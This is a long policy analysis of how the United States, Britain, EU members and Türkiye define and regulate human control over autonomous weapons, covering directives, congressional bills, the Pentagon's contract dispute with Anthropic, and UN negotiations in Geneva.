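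The people rewriting the directive could therefore loosen or tighten it. The president has not instructed them to keep the human judgment test, and pressure for speed could lead them to shorten the reviews. But if they applied the definition of controllability to weapons in flight, they would have to demand more than the current directive does, because nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its communications link.

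The deadline was 3 September, when American diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the last changes to the expert group's report. As of early December, there appears to be no official text of a new directive and no news report that the Pentagon has issued one. The directive may be late, or the Pentagon may have kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. By law, Hegseth must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change and explain it, so some members may know more than the public. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

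Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. He wants Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader directive that would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would address one of the policy's larger gaps, since the directive does not cover software such as Maven when it only recommends targets for people to approve.

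### Senator Gallego's questions about allies

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to accidental attacks on American or allied troops, or on civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict the use of their bases or airspace. An adversary would therefore have a motive to cause such an attack by tampering with a weapon the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

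Parts of this scenario have already happened, in the Patriot attack on a British Tornado and the drone strike on the Latvian oil depot. Neither is known to have involved an autonomous weapon that someone manipulated to attack an ally. But the Latvian strike injured nobody and a minister still lost their job over it, so it is reasonable to expect a deadly incident to put an American base at risk.

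Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, what protected civilians in host countries, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also asked whether, and how often, allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons that the United States fields in their territory or moves through it. The directive has rules for selling or transferring these weapons to other countries, but it does not require American forces to tell a host government before bringing one into its territory.

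Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, Hegseth's office had not replied.

### The defence bill

Congress could use the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets defence policy each year, to limit what a new directive changes. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for 2027 on 5 June, and its Senate counterpart finished a more detailed one on 10 June.

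In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) explains that the Senate committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control, and record how they selected targets. The bill would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it with a new directive. It would also ban using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

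The effect of the rule on intervention would depend on how lawyers interpret it. If an operator must be able to intervene until impact, the rule would exclude drones that keep searching for targets after jamming cuts their link, and operating through jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy. If a timer that makes the drone abandon its mission is enough, the rule would add little to the current directive. The Senate committee does not seem to want the stricter reading, since it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

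The requirement for records is clearer and probably more useful, because it would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked the wrong target. The committee also wants the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses. But the office that would oversee operational testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which would make it hard for the office to check many new weapons.

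The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more decisions to the department. Some Democrats want stricter rules than either committee has proposed. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill would prohibit lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation, and Adam Schiff's would require a designated commander to keep final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons, according to MeriTalk.

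As of June, the Senate bill had not reached the floor, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the full Congress would pass its provisions on autonomy. There is no indication that the provisions have since become law, so they are best treated as committee proposals.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon wants it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November sets earlier deadlines, including talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and the choice of a commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

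Creating a unified combatant command requires legislation. The Senate committee's bill would establish a command for robotics and autonomous systems, so the idea has support in Congress. According to the memo, however, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not act. The Pentagon may therefore be able to build much of the organisation before Congress agrees to it.

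The command's approved mission is to help the armed forces build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Despite its name, it would not deal only with weapons that choose targets, since people will presumably fly many of these systems remotely. The command could still change how much autonomy American forces use, because a force that buys thousands of drones must either train many more operators or let software select more of the targets.

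### The dispute with AI developers

The companies that supply AI to the Pentagon could also limit its use in weapons through their contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). American law and policy do not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract allowing all lawful purposes would still permit them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained the refusal in a statement later that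 day. He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to power them.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering whether to ask the full court to review the ruling.

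The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's safety limits can count as a security threat. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training its model to refuse certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

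Both sides worried about unreliable weapons, since troops could die if a model refused a task in combat or chose the wrong target. A model as unreliable as Amodei described should fail the directive's reviews if officials apply them strictly. The dispute was therefore mostly about whether a company may set its own limit or must trust the Pentagon to set one. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

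The Pentagon's decision to reject a supplier's limit did not change the directive, so Human Rights Watch (2026) slightly overstated its case when it took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. But the decision did leave the directive as the main safeguard, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

NSPM-11 then applied the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Mako and Al-Thani say that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If those requirements are the ones in Directive 3000.09, the agreement does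 not guarantee that a person will approve each attack, and its protection could weaken when the directive changes.

### Why Washington opposes a binding treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgment in distinguishing civilians from combatants, assessing proportionality and taking precautions. On this view, a fixed standard of human control would be unnecessary and too rigid, because a defence against incoming drones may need less human input at the time of an attack than a loitering munition over a city.

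In March 2026 American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They worry that focusing on control over machines could obscure the responsibility of commanders and operators. The American wording keeps attention on people, but it would be difficult to show that a commander had violated it, because good faith is a state of mind. By contrast, investigators can check whether an attack exceeded limits on its area or duration.

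The American objection to rigid rules is strong against a requirement that a person approve every target, but much weaker against the draft discussed in Geneva, which asked for "context-appropriate" judgement and control and let commanders set limits before launch. The Pentagon's directive already requires limits on time and area, and the department's AI principles include reliability and traceability. The United States therefore seems to object less to these measures than to making them international obligations.

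American officials have also said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do, and that fixed rules would handicap it against adversaries that ignore them. A treaty that Russia and China refused to join would do little to address this concern. The United States also argued, in another 2018 white paper, that automated identification and selection of targets can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That may be true of some weapons, but a treaty could allow those and ban others, such as weapons whose behavior nobody can predict.

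Mako and Al-Thani think the American approach offers flexibility in short, narrow engagements but could become a formality in a long war with a high volume of targets. They suggest adding minimum standards for reviews and stricter control for high-risk functions. The United States could adopt both without a treaty, and the next version of the directive would be an obvious place to do so. Washington prefers voluntary international commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023, and pressed for a non-binding instrument before the UN conference in November.

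### Human control and the talks with China

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

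Bessent's wording would not require either country to change much. A commander who activates a weapon and lets it find its own targets is "involved" in the decision, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for that level of involvement. The Chinese phrase sounds stricter and uses a term that the United States had rejected in Geneva, but it refers to AI in general and does not mention the choice of targets. Without an agreed text, neither government has a standard for judging the other's weapons.

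## The United Kingdom

The British standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", gives the armed forces about as much discretion as the American one. British ministers have also promised for years that the country has no "fully autonomous" weapons and will not develop any. The promise adds almost nothing to the standard, although it sounds stricter. Neither requires a person to approve each target.

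### The 2022 policy

The UK's standard comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper on military AI. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, but requires context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. For example, a person might supervise the weapon in real time, or people might control it in advance by setting its "operational parameters", which could include where and for how long it may search.

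The ministry argues that always requiring real-time supervision could constrain the forces unnecessarily, for example when a ship is under attack from hypersonic missiles. This is the easiest case to justify, but the policy does not restrict control through preset limits to ships or to defence. Officials decide case by case, so they could also accept it for a drone that hunts trucks along a road if they thought the limits were tight enough.

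More than 100 outside experts helped the ministry write its ethical principles for AI. The ministry also set up an advisory panel that included Richard Moyes, managing director of the campaign group Article 36, but the panel had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. A year later, Article 36 (2023) was still asking the government to explain what context-appropriate human involvement should entail.

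### What "fully autonomous" means

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". It added that no state should develop or deploy them.

This definition makes the promise circular, because a weapon is fully autonomous only if it lacks the human involvement that British policy already requires. The ministry also judges how much involvement is appropriate, so Britain could buy a drone that picks its own targets and still truthfully say it had no fully autonomous weapons. The table applies the British and American rules to the brigade's drone in the earlier example.

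| How the drone attacks | Under British policy | Under the American directive |
|---|---|---|
| It can attack only a tank that the operator has approved | Can comply | Semi-autonomous |
| It attacks after a countdown unless the operator stops it | Can comply, through real-time supervision | Autonomous, with an operator supervising |
| It loses its link and hunts for tanks in a small area for a few minutes | Can comply, through limits set in advance | Autonomous |
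| It hunts with no limits on area or time | Almost certainly "fully autonomous", so ruled out | Autonomous, and in breach of the rule on time and area |

The present definition is better than the one in the old British doctrine because it covers a crude weapon released without any limits. But nobody outside the ministry can test the promise of human involvement without knowing what officials have accepted for a particular weapon.

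Ministers have sometimes used the promise to avoid a direct question. In June 2023 the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked whether weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. James Cartlidge, a defence minister, replied that there must be context-appropriate human involvement and that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UK minister* (2023). The accurate answer under the 2022 policy was no, though his reply sounded like a yes. A written answer on the website Parallel Parliament is more revealing, because in it the government repeats the promise and then describes the safeguards it will apply "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

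### The House of Lords inquiry

The Lords committee on AI in weapons published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023, after taking evidence from several of the experts in the first section. It concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". The committee wanted meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a working definition of autonomous weapons that did not depend on any particular technology, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It also asked for more information so that Parliament could scrutinise the policy properly.

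In its February 2024 *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the UK government maintained that the call for caution already "mirrors the MoD's approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI*. The government said it had already committed itself to meaningful human control and to human political control of nuclear weapons, and that it was researching the most effective forms of human control. Critics complained that the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

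The two sides disagreed most clearly about defining autonomous weapons. In a debate on 19 April 2024 the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, argued that the law of war already governs these weapons, so defining them would not make their use more lawful. He feared that states that ignore the law would use a definition in negotiations to restrict states that obey it. He also rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement, which he said would be "a gift to our adversaries" (Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*).

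Minto's fear is a reason to negotiate a definition carefully, but it does not justify Britain's lack of one for its own use. The committee wanted a definition so that ministers could make meaningful policy, and the exchange between Villiers and Cartlidge shows how easily people can argue about different things without one. In any case, Britain has since joined the consensus in Geneva on a working characterisation of these weapons.

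Minto also told peers that the ministry would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". That does not follow, because people were involved in both Patriot shootdowns without having real control.

### How JSP 936 applies the policy

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, its rulebook for military AI. A footnote in the first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), corrects Minto's reasoning by requiring human involvement of a kind that "achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects" of an autonomous system. A project could therefore involve a person at every stage and still not meet this requirement.

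The ministry does not explain how much control is meaningful, and it declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, and expects that teams could make most concepts comply. It does, however, impose some firm requirements. The people responsible for a system must:

- state where human involvement takes place and who is accountable in each setting where the forces will use the system, and re-examine this if the setting changes
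- assess the effects on people of every mode, including the most autonomous one
- define the conditions in which the AI will operate, and limit its behaviour by place, time or function
- take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

These rules resemble both Article 36's conditions and the Pentagon's directive. The second rule would cover the countdown mode on the brigade's drone, even if the brigade never meant to use that mode.

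JSP 936 applies to more software than the American directive does. It covers programs that recognise objects in surveillance footage or support commanders' decisions, so a British counterpart to Maven would have to comply. When software advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence recommends identifying other sources of information, to show how far the software might influence the decision. Such a check might have helped the planners who relied on an outdated record of the school in Minab. But the check is good practice rather than a requirement, because JSP 936 words it with "should" instead of "must".

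The rulebook also describes an "autonomous system" as one that can act on high-level goals from human operators and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. This is close to the old doctrine but drops the requirement that the machine understand "higher-level intent". A machine that performs only pre-programmed actions is "automated", a category that might well include the radar-hunting Harpy. The description covers all military systems, not just weapons, but it shows that the ministry was able to write a working definition when it needed one.

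Approval depends on a project's ethical risk.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, such as the Army |

The rating reflects the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. In the American system, by contrast, a weapon's ability to select targets normally triggers two senior reviews, however safe its designers think it is. JSP 936 singles out AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention, and a weapon that selected people would presumably be contentious enough to need approval at the highest level. But the level of approval depends on how well officials expect the safeguards to work, so confident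 officials could keep the decision at a lower level than sceptical ones would.

The ministry calls the rulebook an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools it depends on are still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. This is sensible for software that schedules lorries, but for a weapon it could weaken the rules meant to ensure human control.

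### Al Carns and the review of the rules

In February 2026 the government began reviewing the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, which it said must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". It is unclear whether the review covers targeting, because that description would also fit regulations on where the forces may test and fly drones.

Three months later, after a drone industry summit in Riga, armed forces minister Al Carns told Charles Clover of the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop. But he also said the forces need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", arguing that adversaries will not hold back. Carns said his view was consistent with government policy and that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

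Carns was probably right about the policy. The 2022 paper never contained the principle that humans should always choose the targets, although the newspaper presented his remark as part of a re-examination of that principle. His example of existing missiles suggests he meant that nobody need be able to intervene after launch, provided that people had first set suitable limits, which is existing policy. But he could also have meant that a weapon could do without those limits, and the government would call such a weapon fully autonomous.

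The Financial Times reports that some officials are pushing to go further and make human involvement optional. At present it is compulsory, and only its form is flexible. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. But she warned that doing so could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

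### The Defence Investment Plan

Nothing in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (June 2026) allows strikes without human approval of each target, although some blogs say the plan does. It sets out how the ministry intends to spend £298 billion over four years, including more than £5 billion on autonomous systems, and a spending plan would be unlikely to change the rules on the use of force.

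The passage that comes closest is about Proteus, an uncrewed naval helicopter that has shown it can "make decisions, and act independently". Its intended roles include hunting submarines, patrolling and carrying supplies, and the passage does not mention a decision to attack. The ministry is also giving £100 million to a taskforce whose projects include swarms of drones that use AI, but it does not explain who would approve their attacks either. It says some of its other AI spending will help people make decisions, such as £80 million for software to help land commanders decide faster.

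The plan is poor evidence either way, because it leaves out highly sensitive programmes and a spending document that does not mention approval does not change whether approval is required. The blogs are mainly wrong about where the permission comes from. The 2022 policy already allows a weapon to strike without approval of each target if people have set appropriate limits.

### Where people would decide in ASGARD and NYX

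Project ASGARD is a network that connects the British Army's sensors and weapons and uses AI to help find targets and speed up strikes. The Army's force in Estonia already uses it, and the UK Ministry of Defence plans to spend £370 million over four years to develop and expand it. The weapon that carries out a strike might be a howitzer, a missile or a one-way attack drone.

ASGARD will be part of a wider "digital targeting web" that links what the ministry calls sensors, deciders and effectors, so the decision to strike comes between finding a target and firing at it. The ministry does not say that every decider is a person, and it describes ASGARD as connecting "sensors, AI, and weapons to find, decide, and strike".

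If the software finds a column of trucks and an officer orders artillery to fire at it, a person has approved the target and no autonomous weapon is involved. The danger, as with Maven, is that the officer may not check what the software has found. If the officer instead sends a drone to search a road and attack any military truck it recognises, the officer has approved an area and a class of vehicle, and the drone selects the target. ASGARD could support either attack, and British policy could permit both.

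Project NYX will provide up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030, at a cost of £220 million, to operate alongside Apache attack helicopters. "Autonomous" might mean only that the drones fly without a pilot. The Apache's crew would be the obvious choice to approve the drones' attacks, perhaps over a short radio link that is harder to jam than one to a distant base. But the crew would also be flying a helicopter in combat, so they could not give several drones as much attention as a dedicated operator could.

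The hardest decision is what a NYX drone should do if it loses contact with the crew. It could hold its fire and return, finish an attack on a target the crew had already chosen, or keep looking for targets to attack inside an area the crew had set. JSP 936 does not specify which, but it requires the people in charge to state where humans are involved and who is accountable. The ministry's investment plan contains no such statement for NYX or ASGARD. Without one, Parliament cannot know which decisions British crews will make themselves.

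### The written policy in December 2026

Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, restated the policy in a parliamentary answer around the start of December. He said that autonomous weapons could extend the forces' capabilities, reduce risk to personnel and help them operate where an enemy contests access. Britain would seek to use such weapons responsibly, with context-appropriate human involvement, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, which relies on the UK Defence Journal. The standard is the same as in 2022, but Pollard emphasised the benefits of the weapons Britain would use more than the limits on development that Cartlidge had stressed.

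Pollard also confirmed that Britain had joined the consensus on the new UN mandate, which allows states to recommend a binding protocol. This contrasts with Minto's "gift to our adversaries" remark and with Britain's position in September 2025, when it did not join the 42 states that were ready to negotiate (Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). Joining the consensus does not mean that Britain now wants a treaty, since the United States and Russia accepted the same mandate.

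The 2022 paper and JSP 936 remain the published policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), its report on the officers responsible for ethical AI, still cites both. New rules may be close, however. The investment plan promises "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use, and the ministry has committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published the frameworks or a revised JSP 936 by early December.

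The frameworks could specify when a person must approve each target, which the present policy leaves open. They could also make human involvement optional, as some officials want, but only if ministers dropped both the word "must" in the 2022 paper and their promise about fully autonomous weapons.

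## Other European members and Türkiye

Most governments in continental Europe describe human control about as flexibly as Britain does. They disagree more about whether to write it into a treaty. Belgium and Norway want treaty negotiations, Poland and Estonia have opposed binding rules, and several larger countries have not committed to either position.

### The European Union's common position

In November 2025 the European Union (2025) told the parties to the CCW that people must retain "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over lethal autonomous weapons and remain accountable for decisions to use force. It supported the two-tier approach and expected concrete results from the Geneva talks by the end of 2026.

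Twenty-eight of NATO's 32 members share this wording. They are 23 of the EU's 27 members, along with Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Norway, which co-sponsored the paper. The other four are the United States, Canada, Britain and Türkiye. Ukraine also co-sponsored the paper, although many of its drones now finish their attacks after losing contact with their crews.

Ukraine could do so because the phrase does not specify when a person must exercise control. A commander who confines a drone to one road for ten minutes could claim to have met the standard. The EU wording asks for slightly more than the American standard because it includes the word "control", which American delegates rejected in Geneva four months later. In a statement to the Conference on Disarmament, another negotiating body in Geneva, the European Union went further and called for human judgement and control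 over the use of force "at all times". A drone that keeps searching for targets after its link fails could meet that test only if limits set before launch count as control throughout the flight.

The EU's common position does not call for a treaty. On 7 September 2026, in the general debate before the review conference, the EU called the expert group's agreed elements an important milestone and promised to build on them. It did not ask for negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a machine-generated transcript. EU members control their own defence policy, and they probably could not have agreed on more.

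Austria and Ireland, which belong to the EU but not to NATO, wanted much more. Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. The day after the general debate, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and Ireland said that more conceptual discussion would "run counter to the needs of the moment", according to the United Nations transcript for 8 September. Austria, Ireland and Belgium were later among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations.

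The EU has more direct influence through its money. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, requires meaningful human control over lethal decisions as a condition of funding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). The fund's 2021 regulation is narrower. It excludes lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow such control over strikes against people. A weapon might therefore qualify if its operator could intervene but did not have to, and lawyers could argue about whether a strike on a crewed tank counts as a strike against people. The rule also does not restrict governments that buy weapons with their own money, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems.

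### France and Germany

France and Germany have promoted the two-tier approach together since 2021, but they describe the banned class differently.

France would ban "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", which it defines as those operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It calls other weapons with autonomous functions "partially autonomous" and would allow them if people keep sufficient control through measures taken over the weapon's whole life. French diplomats have said that people can exercise this control when they develop and program the weapon and when they define the framework in which it will operate.

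The brigade's drone from the earlier example would be "partially autonomous" under this scheme even if it lost its link and selected a tank by itself, provided a commander had set suitable limits. Hardly any army would want a weapon outside its chain of command, so France would give up very little by accepting its own ban. The British promise about fully autonomous weapons has the same weakness.

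Germany would ban weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war and require human control "at all times" over all others with autonomous functions, according to the Lieber Institute. It says humans must make life-and-death decisions, but the level of control needed depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do. It also distinguishes control in design, such as limits built into the software, from control in use.

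The German ban would cover only weapons that are already unlawful to use, although a treaty could still help by making the ban explicit and extending it to development. The requirement for control at all times matters more, but how much more is unclear. Read literally, it would rule out a drone that attacks after jamming has cut its link. If control built in at the design stage is enough, that drone could be allowed. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but as the Lieber Institute describes the two countries' positions, neither would ban weapons on that ground alone.

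Both governments joined the September 2025 statement in which a group of states said they were ready to negotiate. In the text, reproduced in ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the states praised the draft for following the two-tier approach.

A year later their language was more guarded. On 7 September 2026 France asked for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The next day it said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work with states that disagreed. It also listed issues that experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for testing, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

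Germany's delegate called the expert group's report "an excellent result" and looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument", but did not ask for negotiations or say whether the instrument should be binding. Germany may have held back for tactical reasons, since it had just helped write a neutral paper on the options. But four months earlier, the Lieber Institute had described Germany as one of the most consistent advocates of regulation, and in September France made the clearer offer to negotiate.

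### The Netherlands and Belgium

The Netherlands chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, and this made Dutch views less visible. According to ThePrint, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in March that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's deadline for a binding treaty. When he presented the final report on 8 September, he called it a "monumental result" and said it reflected no single delegation's preferred outcome. He made both remarks as chair, so they are not good evidence of what the Dutch government wants.

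The Netherlands appears to have last made a national statement on the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee in autumn 2025. In that statement, *UNGA 1C80*, the government recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and called for clear measures, not tied to any particular technology, wherever existing law falls short. These measures would protect the international legal order and give industry a framework for "responsible innovation". The government did not specify that they should be binding.

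Dutch ministers had sounded more determined in 2022. According to *The Political Landscape* (2025), an overview on a website that campaigns for a treaty, they told parliament that they were committed to an international ban, preferably in a protocol to the CCW. By May 2026 the Lieber Institute was grouping the Netherlands with governments that would rather rely on existing law and the circumstances of each operation than define meaningful human control rigidly. The two accounts are compatible if the ban covers only weapons entirely outside human control. But the emphasis has moved from prohibition to military needs, and the war in Ukraine is the obvious reason.

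Within NATO, Belgium has been the most active supporter of a treaty. Its parliament called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and its government co-sponsored Austria's resolution in 2023. At the September 2026 debate, Belgium presented the joint options paper. Its delegate stressed that the paper was impartial and left out any route outside the CCW. But two months later, Belgium co-sponsored the proposal for negotiations, CNA reports.

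A state can support a treaty without wanting strict human control. Belgium did not specify in its September statement how much control a person should have, so the best guide to its standard is the common EU wording, which a drone that chooses its own targets could satisfy.

### Italy, Spain and Norway

Italy and Spain insist on human judgement and control, but neither demands a binding treaty. Italy told the September meeting that it had started with "a higher level of ambition" three years earlier. It considered the agreed definition broad enough for states to refine "in the negotiation of a future instrument", so it evidently expects negotiations. Since Italy accepts that people may exercise control indirectly, its standard would allow a commander to set limits and then leave the choice of target to the weapon.

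Spain said the two-tier approach had been one of its priorities from the beginning. It welcomed the measures on human control and accountability, and warned that developments would continue whether or not diplomats caught up. However, it asked only for "the best possible mandate" within the CCW, which could describe almost any option then under discussion.

Norway, which is outside the EU but shares its wording on human control, was much more specific. It regretted the loss of measures that would have given the wording more substance, such as requiring human authorisation for changes to a weapon's mission. That rule would have stopped a drone permitted to hunt tanks on one road from moving to another road by itself.

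Norway wanted a mandate to negotiate, with a legally binding instrument as one aim. It also wanted the mandate to allow guidelines and other practical measures, so that a dispute over legal form would not hold up everything else. Technical experts could meet alongside the negotiators, as they did in the early 2000s when states negotiated the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war. This looks like a sensible compromise, because the United States had asked for technical subgroups at the same meeting. Norway also acknowledged that states had not yet determined "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie". Governments can avoid that question by using the phrase "context-appropriate".

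Neighbouring Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, welcomed the report and hoped to build on it, but did not call for negotiations.

### Poland and the Baltic states

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have said much less. None of them spoke in the debates of 7 and 8 September, so the EU's statement is the most recent one on their behalf. None of the four appears to have made a recent national statement setting out its own standard of human control.

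The evidence about their views on a treaty is older and second-hand. In April 2025 *The Political Landscape* listed Poland and Estonia among 12 states opposed to binding rules, together with Britain, the United States and Russia. It did not list Latvia or Lithuania, but they may be among the 54 states it counted as undecided without naming them. Poland also co-sponsored the American-led draft articles of 2023. The Lieber Institute places "various" Baltic and central and eastern European members among the more reserved states, without naming them.

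That reserve would be understandable. All four countries have left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the threat from Russia, and they are unlikely to be eager for another weapons ban so soon. But they also share the EU's position that people must retain judgement and control, and the drones that struck Latvia's oil depot in May gave them a reason to want reliable limits on where such weapons can fly.

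### What Germany and Poland are buying

Germany's purchases test its policy more than its speeches do. In February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved orders for loitering munitions from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. The initial orders totalled more than half a billion euros, and the first drones were for the German brigade in Lithuania.

Helsing says its HX-2 drone can search for a target, recognise it again and attack it without a data link. It also says a person can stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Nobody can supervise a drone that is out of contact, so both claims can be true only if a person makes those decisions before the link fails.

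Germany, the buyer, has said only in general terms who selects the target. According to the Lieber Institute, its position is that humans decide over life and death, and its armed forces' guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal systems that operate outside meaningful human oversight. That should prevent the brigade from releasing an HX-2 with no limits, but it does not establish whether a soldier must mark each vehicle or may approve an area and a type of vehicle and let the drone choose targets within those limits. That will depend on the software settings and rules of engagement that the brigade receives.

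Poland is building an anti-drone network called San on its eastern border. In January 2026 the government ordered 18 batteries, which will combine radars with guns, missiles and interceptor drones. Poland does not appear to have said publicly whether a crew member must approve each shot or may switch a battery to automatic.

Automatic fire is easier to justify for San than for a drone that hunts vehicles, because San defends against incoming objects that may arrive in large numbers. But San could also hit airliners, rescue helicopters and allied jets that use the same sky. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, when they had fewer small drones to confuse them. Poland could reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only below a certain height, or only after it has closed the airspace.

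Larger programmes raise the question of who controls the software. France, Germany and Spain planned a future combat aircraft that would fly with uncrewed "remote carriers", while Italy is developing another with Britain and Japan. Official descriptions of the first programme emphasise that its autonomous components will remain under meaningful human control. The Lieber Institute doubts how far European governments can enforce their own standards, because even these projects rely heavily on American cloud services, components and algorithms for combining sensor data. The algorithms are the greatest concern because software that identifies which radar returns belong to a tank might affect who chooses a target, especially if the buyer cannot inspect or change it, whereas a server that only stores data does not.

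### Türkiye's position

Türkiye uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which is stricter than the EU's wording. In October 2025 it told the General Assembly's First Committee that it was committed to ensuring that this and other principles guide developments in AI, including military AI (Türkiye, 2025). *The Political Landscape* records that in 2022 Türkiye said autonomous weapons without such control conflict with the law of war, and that commanders and operators must be involved in the decision loop and bear the ultimate responsibility.

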